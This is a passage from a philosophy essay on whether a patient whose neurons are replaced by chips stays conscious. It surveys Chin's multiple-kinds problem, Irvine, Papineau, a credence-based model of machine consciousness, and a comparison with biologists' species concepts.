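The coarse chip removes both the biology and the finer computation, while each of the other two operations removes only one. Suppose the coarse chip has already given "absent", and we ignore the last row for now. If disrupting the living brain also gives "absent", F rises to about 0.95. If it gives "present", B rises to 0.905. So the surgeons could distinguish F from B without building a fine chip.

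The last row makes a result of "absent" less decisive. That result would show that consciousness needs the finer computation, but not that the finer computation could produce consciousness without biology. On Prinz's theory, for example, destroying the gamma rhythm in a living brain should abolish consciousness, but we would still need a fine chip to test whether the same rhythm was enough without biology.

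It may also be hard to disrupt only one level. Campero and colleagues note that the timing of spikes may be critical to the sense of smell. If the electrodes scrambled the woman's timing everywhere, she might no longer be able to tell coffee from petrol, and the surgeons would have changed her psychology as well. A drug would also alter the chemistry of her neurons, which the experiment was supposed to leave alone. The surgeons would have to check the coarse levels and the biology of the disrupted brain as carefully as they would check a chip.

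### Without the instrument

Any instrument scientists could build today would have to measure something other than consciousness itself. Suppose it measured the gamma rhythm. It would read "present" for every chip that preserved the rhythm and "absent" for every chip that lost it, whether or not the patients were conscious. The results would seem to confirm F only because the designers had assumed it.

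Reports do not assume a theory in this way. But if the chips preserve everything that affects what the woman says, her reports leave the probabilities of C, F and B at one third each, whether the chips are coarse or fine. The reverse experiment keeps her neurons alive but has the same problem, because a disruption that doesn't change her speech won't change her reports either.

The exception is a coarse chip that makes her complain. Suppose she says her experience has faded, and we treat this as an "absent" reading from an instrument that is right 80 per cent of the time. C falls to 0.11, and F and B rise to 0.44 each. We have some evidence that the coarse levels were not enough, but none about whether she is missing her neurons or the finer computation. A chip fine enough to separate F from B would probably also stop her complaining, so we would no longer have her complaints as evidence.

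## When several levels fit the evidence equally well

Scientists often accept a claim because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do, even if no single experiment could prove it. Chemists, for example, identify water with H₂O because this explains how water behaves. So if surgeons can't find out by experiment which level consciousness depends on, we might still be able to infer it from which hypothesis best explains the evidence. Prinz recommends this kind of reasoning, called inference to the best explanation, for establishing what consciousness is. But he also says that changing one level at a time seems to be the only way to find out which levels matter. Chin points out that Prinz never explains why inference to the best explanation couldn't help with this too. Chin's answer is that hypotheses about different levels explain the evidence equally well.

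### One kind inside another

In Chin's argument, a kind is a group of creatures that share an underlying structure. If Prinz's theory of human consciousness is correct, and surgeons have made the perfect functional duplicate he imagined, then two structures can explain why conscious humans behave as they do. One is the neurofunctional structure in Prinz's theory, which includes living neurons firing in the gamma range. The other has the same organisation but leaves out some of the biology.

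Anyone with the neurofunctional structure also has the more abstract one, just as every steel-sprung mousetrap is a mousetrap. The narrow, neurofunctional kind contains only the humans, and the wide kind also contains their duplicates. Chin's "multiple-kinds problem" is to determine which kind contains all conscious beings and nothing else.

In Chin's problem, every conscious human belongs to both kinds, so studying more humans doesn't help decide between them. This differs from multiple realisability, where Putnam asked what humans and octopuses could have in common despite their different brains.

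In humans, consciousness and the neurofunctional structure always occur together. We can explain this equally well by identifying consciousness with that structure or with the abstract structure. The first identification implies that the duplicates are not conscious and the second implies that they are, but we would be drawing either conclusion without any evidence about the duplicates themselves.

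Simplicity doesn't favour identifying consciousness with either the neurofunctional structure or the abstract one, because both theories need both structures. The abstract structure explains why the duplicates behave like humans without having human brains, and the neurofunctional structure explains how humans carry out the abstract one. The theories disagree only about which structure is consciousness. In his thesis, Chin adds that neither theory is more unified than the other. The abstract theory treats living neurons as one way of realising consciousness, while the neurofunctional theory treats consciousness as one way of realising the abstract structure.

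A functionalist might reply that the wide kind gives a neater account of what people say. If the duplicate is conscious, "I'm in pain" is true whether a human or the duplicate says it, and we don't need to suppose that either is mistaken. But a theory gains support by explaining what we observe. We observe the duplicate saying it is in pain, which both theories explain by its organisation, but we can't assume that what it says is true, because that is the point in dispute.

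Choosing the fullest structure found in conscious humans, as a supporter of biology might suggest, would include too much. Conscious humans also have hearts, which keep the brain supplied with oxygen, but few people would call the heart part of consciousness. Chin's thesis cites chapter 6 of Elizabeth Irvine's 2013 book on the science of consciousness, which explains how scientists separate a mechanism's components from its background conditions. They do this by changing one thing while holding others constant, as in Prinz's test, so the suggestion relies on the same experiment that could not show which level matters.

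Chin acknowledges in the thesis that his argument shows only that the standards scientists currently use to justify such identifications, like simplicity and unification, give no reason to prefer one structure over another. It leaves open whether someone could find a better standard.

### A patient who belongs to some of the kinds

Each added level of description defines another kind. Many people and machines could remember a telephone number for ten seconds. Fewer would do it by storage and silent rehearsal, and fewer still would use the woman's algorithm for keeping the digits in order. We can then require the same timing of spikes, the same steps in the dendrites, and finally living neurons. This gives six kinds, each contained in the one before. Before her operation, the woman belonged to all six. If her chips preserve everything down to the timing of spikes, she now belongs to only the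 first four.

Six kinds in a row is the tidy version. Chin cites William Wimsatt's argument that evolution tends to produce systems whose levels are hard to separate and put in order, and chips could add to the disorder. One chip might keep the timing of spikes and lose the response to dopamine, while another did the reverse. Suppose that consciousness might require any combination of four features: spike timing, dendritic steps, the response to neuromodulators, and living cells. Each feature is either required or not, so there are

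2⁴ = 16

possible kinds, including one that requires none of the four. A healthy human belongs to all 16. A patient whose chips preserve only timing and the response to neuromodulators belongs to 2² = 4 of them. If engineers add the dendritic steps, the patient belongs to eight, and the other eight all require living cells.

The patient with imperfect chips also differs from Prinz's duplicate in behaving differently under some conditions. We might hope that these differences would show which structure matters. Chin's thesis describes a debate about pain in human foetuses that suggests otherwise. As he reported it in 2015, scientists had proposed three structures as the basis of foetal consciousness:

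| Structure | Approximate age at which it appears |
|---|---|
| Indirect connections from the thalamus to the cortex, through a layer called the subplate | 16–18 weeks |
| Direct connections from the thalamus to the cortex | 23–24 weeks |
| Constant, synchronous electrical activity in those connections | 29–30 weeks |

Each structure builds on the earlier ones. The behaviour becomes more complex too. Foetuses begin to move away from touch at about 14 weeks. Premature babies make measurable movements away from a harmful stimulus by 26 weeks, and at 28 to 30 weeks their faces respond to a heel prick much as an adult's face responds to pain. Scientists can use the structures to explain the behaviour, but adults who report pain have gone through all three stages, so their reports don't show which stage was enough. (All three proposals also assume that pain requires the cortex, which some scientists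 dispute.)

The woman is in a similar position if she remembers numbers normally but fails during a fever. Her failure may show that the chips lack some structure her neurons had, but it doesn't show whether she needed that structure to hear the digits in her head.

### Irvine's proposal to drop the concept

Irvine found the same difficulty in research on healthy adults. As Chin recounts her argument, some theories hold that people are conscious only of what is available to attention, working memory and report, and scientists who accept these theories ask people what they saw. Others, including Block and Victor Lamme, hold that people experience more than they can report. They consider reports a poor test and prefer to make people choose between answers, even when people believe they saw nothing, because the choices may show sensitivity to the stimulus.

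Scientists find different brain activity depending on which of these tests they use. Success at forced choices goes with brief synchrony between neurons and with signals that loop between neighbouring stages of processing. Reports also require longer synchrony and loops that extend across much of the brain. The activity required for reports therefore includes the activity that goes with forced choices, a nesting also found in the case of the foetuses.

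Irvine concludes that brain measurements give no independent evidence about which theory is right, because scientists chose each measurement for its match with one of the behavioural tests. Collecting more data has made the problem worse, because each new test tends to pick out another structure. A scanner for checking chip patients would have the same problem if engineers calibrated it on people's reports.

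She recommends that scientists stop using the concept of consciousness. They can already describe different types of attention, perception and neural processing without it. The surgeons would then report that the woman had kept her rehearsal and spike timing but lost the steps in her dendrites, and would not ask whether she was conscious.

Chin thinks this is premature. Behaviourism discouraged research on consciousness for much of the twentieth century, and a dedicated science of it began only in the 1990s, so the classification may improve. He also notes that Irvine gives no example of scientists abandoning a concept because it turned out to cover several kinds. Her advice would make laboratory reports clearer. But a woman deciding whether to have the operation would want to know if she would feel anything afterwards, and she couldn't learn that from a complete list of preserved structures.

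### Looking for a natural kind

Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne are more hopeful. In 2010 they proposed a way to investigate consciousness in patients in a vegetative state, who have periods of wakefulness but show no clear sign of awareness. They suggested that scientists treat consciousness as a natural kind, meaning a property that supports reliable predictions because of the way nature works. As Chin explains the method, researchers start with rough signs of consciousness, find out which ones occur together, and ask what property best explains the clustering. They can then test for that property and correct the rough signs.

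Shea and Bayne compare consciousness with hepatitis C. Doctors first identified the disease by its symptoms, and the discovery of the virus responsible later gave them a definitive test. Shea and Bayne see no good reason why consciousness should be different.

Chin replies that the familiar successes of this method involve mistakes rather than borderline cases. Chemists could expose fool's gold because it lacks the atomic structure of gold, whereas a borderline case has some of the hidden structures and lacks others. Suppose two viruses had always infected people together. Doctors who studied only these patients could not tell which virus caused the disease. If they later met someone with just one virus, they could watch for symptoms. The chip patient is like that person, except that her reports take the place of symptoms, and the chips may guarantee those reports whether or not she has any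 experience.

The method is therefore most useful for patients whose brains resemble the ones it started from. If a scan revealed the full set of structures in an unresponsive patient, that would be good evidence of consciousness on every theory Irvine discusses, but a scan that revealed only the local loops would raise the same problem again. Block accepts a similar restriction. He assumes that humans share a neural signature of consciousness with mammals that have similar senses, but not that octopuses or conscious machines would share it. A theory with this scope could be very successful without giving the woman any information about her chips.

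### Papineau's doubt about the facts

Prinz thinks the question about the duplicate has an answer that we can never know, but David Papineau doubts that it has an answer. In work from 2002 and 2003 that Chin examines, Papineau considers a "silicon doppelgänger" much like Prinz's duplicate. He argues that the concept of consciousness is too vague to settle whether the doppelgänger is conscious, and that not even God could tell whether it was in pain.

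Papineau's argument begins with how we form concepts of our own experiences. He says that a person thinking about pain uses an actual or imagined pain as an example and thinks of "that experience". Nothing in this act specifies whether "that" refers to a physical state, a computational one, or some other state that occurs at the same time. We use the concept to keep track of experiences in human beings, and all of these states would sort human beings in the same way. Papineau concludes that the concept refers to none of them in particular.

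He compares this with an Arctic people's traditional word for whale oil, an example he takes from Block. When traders bring a petroleum product that looks and burns the same, the speakers must decide whether the old word covers it. Their earlier usage doesn't settle the matter, because until then everything that looked right had also come from whales, and there is no fact about oil that they have failed to discover.

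Most people find this hard to accept about experience. Papineau expresses the intuition as "Surely a light is on, or it is not." He replies that our concept is vague, not how things are for the doppelgänger, and that we resist this conclusion because we so easily slip into thinking of experience as separate from the physical world.

Chin shows that the argument is incomplete, because two properties can sort people in the same way without our concept being vague between them. Even if everyone of above-average height also had a thigh bone of above-average length, "tall" would still refer to height. If consciousness is a natural kind, our concept of it may refer to a particular structure we have not yet identified, just as people could refer to gold before they knew about atoms.

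Papineau's view is more plausible for small differences between levels than for large ones. Suppose that consciousness requires spikes to be accurate to within two milliseconds on one theory, and three on another. It would be surprising if our concept of consciousness had always been precise enough to decide between them, and Papineau argued in 1993 that the necessary complexity probably comes in degrees, with no clear cut-off. It is much harder to believe that there is no fact about whether a patient who screams and begs for anaesthetic is in agony or feels nothing. Mogensen's reply to Chalmers placed the vagueness in the middle of the replacement series, but on Papineau's view there would still be vagueness at the end.

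### Agnosticism and degrees of belief

McClelland's agnosticism is easier to defend than either Prinz's or Papineau's position, because it requires only that we withhold a verdict until there is solid scientific evidence for one. Chin objects that Prinz and Papineau both infer from the failure of one method that no method could work, but McClelland's rule doesn't require that inference. Chin's argument also supports agnosticism by explaining why even a large amount of evidence about humans may not be evidence about the duplicate.

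Someone who hasn't decided which level matters for consciousness can still distinguish between patients with different chips. If a finer chip preserves everything a coarser one does and more, it is at least as likely to preserve consciousness, so they can prefer the finer chip.

Chandaria and colleagues turn this sort of reasoning into a model with five levels. The user divides a degree of belief, or credence, among the levels according to how likely each is to be the critical one, and judges how strongly the evidence indicates that a system has what consciousness would require at each level. A network of probabilities links the levels, and the overall result is a weighted average across them. The researchers treat a requirement for a particular material as an additional condition on the levels, not as a sixth level.

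A simplified calculation for the woman shows how the result depends on the starting credences. The figures are invented, and living neurons have a separate row to keep the arithmetic simple. Her chips preserve the first three items and lose the last two.

| The finest thing consciousness requires | Do the chips preserve it? | A functionalist's credence | A biological naturalist's credence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
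| Her abilities and methods | Yes | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Average activity in her networks | Yes | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Spike timing | Yes | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Steps in the dendrites | No | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Living neurons | No | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Each person adds the credences in the first three rows to get the probability that the woman is conscious. The functionalist gets 0.80 and the biological naturalist gets 0.08. They agree completely about what the chips do, so measuring her spikes more accurately would not bring their probabilities closer. A chip that also preserved the dendritic steps would raise their figures to 0.90 and 0.20.

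Chandaria and colleagues check their model on a human and a thermostat, for which it gives the expected results, and then apply it to current large language models. The probability that such a language model has the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which credences they stipulate and how they read the evidence. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to the assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. How they divide credence among the levels affects the result as much as how they read the evidence.

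They say the approach supports "a structured agnosticism", in which people state their theoretical commitments and adjust them as evidence arrives. This improves on arguments in which one person means the algorithm, another means the living cell, and neither notices. Engineers can also use it to see which changes to a system would alter someone's opinion, and by how much.

The framework does not solve the multiple-kinds problem, because it needs credences that it does not supply. Both structures predict the same human evidence, so the functionalist who starts with a credence of 0.35 in spike timing and 0.10 in living neurons will still favour spike timing by the same ratio after studying a million more brains. The framework also excludes views on which nobody could discover how experience depends on organisation. Chandaria and colleagues exclude these views for methodological reasons and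 don't claim to have refuted them. Prinz thinks part of this dependence will stay hidden, so he would probably question the assumption that it can be discovered.

### The comparison with species

Chin's own remedy comes from biology. Biologists have never agreed on what a species is, and Chin cites a 2004 survey by Jerry Coyne and Allen Orr that counts at least nine definitions as serious competitors. He concentrates on three:

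- On the biological concept, a species is a group of populations that can breed with one another but not with outsiders.
- On the phylogenetic concept, it is the smallest recognisable group with its own line of descent.
- On the ecological concept, it is a lineage that occupies its own niche and evolves separately from others.

These definitions can give different species counts for the same animals. Suppose that birds on two sides of a mountain range have distinct ancestries but breed together when they meet. They form one species on the biological concept and two on the phylogenetic concept, with both of those falling within the single biological species. Biologists reconstructing the history of life usually prefer the phylogenetic concept, while those asking why nature contains separate groups at all usually prefer the biological one. They avoid confusion by saying which concept they are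 using, without having to prove the others wrong.

Chin suggests doing the same for conscious states. Scientists could give one name to the neurofunctional states that only humans have, and another to the more abstract states that humans share with their duplicates. They could then use whichever suited their research. In his thesis, Chin calls this an empirically constrained stipulation, because scientists may choose only between kinds they have discovered and found useful in explanations.

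The proposal fits the many-level case well because it doesn't require a single line between conscious and unconscious systems, so each added level just needs another name. Chin also uses it to reconcile researchers who seem to contradict one another. Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider proposed in 2017 that a machine would be conscious if it could make selected information available throughout the system and monitor its own processing. Harry Haladjian and Carlos Montemayor argued in 2016 that consciousness depends on biological processes that give humans emotion and empathy. On Chin's reading, the two groups are investigating different kinds of state, and each can be right about the kind it studies.

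He admits that biologists have an advantage because they already know that interbreeding, descent and ecological niches explain different things. Nobody yet knows precisely which states will be useful for explaining artificial systems, so the first classification would have to be provisional.

A more serious difference is that there seems to be a further fact about the woman that rival definitions could miss. Once we know which birds breed with each other, who descended from whom, and where each population lives, there is no further fact about the birds to miss. But surgeons could agree on every structure the woman has kept and lost, and on a name for each, and still wonder whether she feels anything. Chalmers wrote in 1996 that whether a mouse has experience is not a matter for stipulation. Block similarly complains that after scientists have stipulated that some creature is conscious, we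 can still ask whether its so-called consciousness feels the same as ours.

Godfrey-Smith's classification of animal experience, which Chin discusses, differs from the division between neurofunctional and abstract states. Godfrey-Smith separates simple feelings, such as pain, thirst and shortness of breath, from experiences that integrate several senses with memory and attention. He calls only the integrated kind "conscious", so he can ask whether damage feels like anything to a squid without asking whether the squid is conscious. Both kinds are feelings, so a squid with only the simple kind would still feel pain. By contrast, people disagree about whether a system with only the abstract states would feel anything at all.

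Chin's classification would leave nothing out if Papineau is right that there is no hidden fact. If Prinz is right that there is one, the classification is a sensible way for scientists to talk while they don't know it. Chin argues that stipulation is compatible with all the main theories of vagueness, including one on which vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. Stipulation may be compatible with that theory, but if the theory is true, a stipulated boundary could be in the wrong place.

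### Feeling and moral concern

Chin acknowledges that his proposal doesn't explain the subjective significance of the new kinds. The phrase "what it is like" doesn't help to distinguish them. He suggests looking at what each structure enables a system to do. Some basic structures might support what it is like to be an artificial patient, to which things happen, and others what it is like to be an artificial agent, which acts. This could give the kinds some psychological content, but it assumes that there is something it is like to have the structure.

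He also asks which kinds matter morally, and how we should relieve the suffering of artificial patients or take account of the lives of artificial agents. Biologists can choose a definition of species that suits their interests, but here the people choosing may have interests that conflict with the patient's. Suppose the woman needs another operation, and the hospital adopts the narrow definition, on which only beings with living neurons feel pain. The hospital could then save money on anaesthetic without having discovered anything about her.

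Some philosophers would let morality guide the definition. Putnam wrote in 1964 that, if we had to decide, it would be better to count robots as conscious, because discriminating by the hardness of their body parts seemed as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Papineau thinks that in practice we would quickly come to treat a silicon doppelgänger as conscious, and that it would be dangerous to delay moral decisions until we had an answer about its experience. This advice is easy to follow in the woman's case, because she says she feels pain, anaesthetic costs little, and wrongly withholding it could do terrible harm. The surgeons can give it to her without deciding which kind contains all and only the conscious beings, but their caution would not be evidence that she was conscious.
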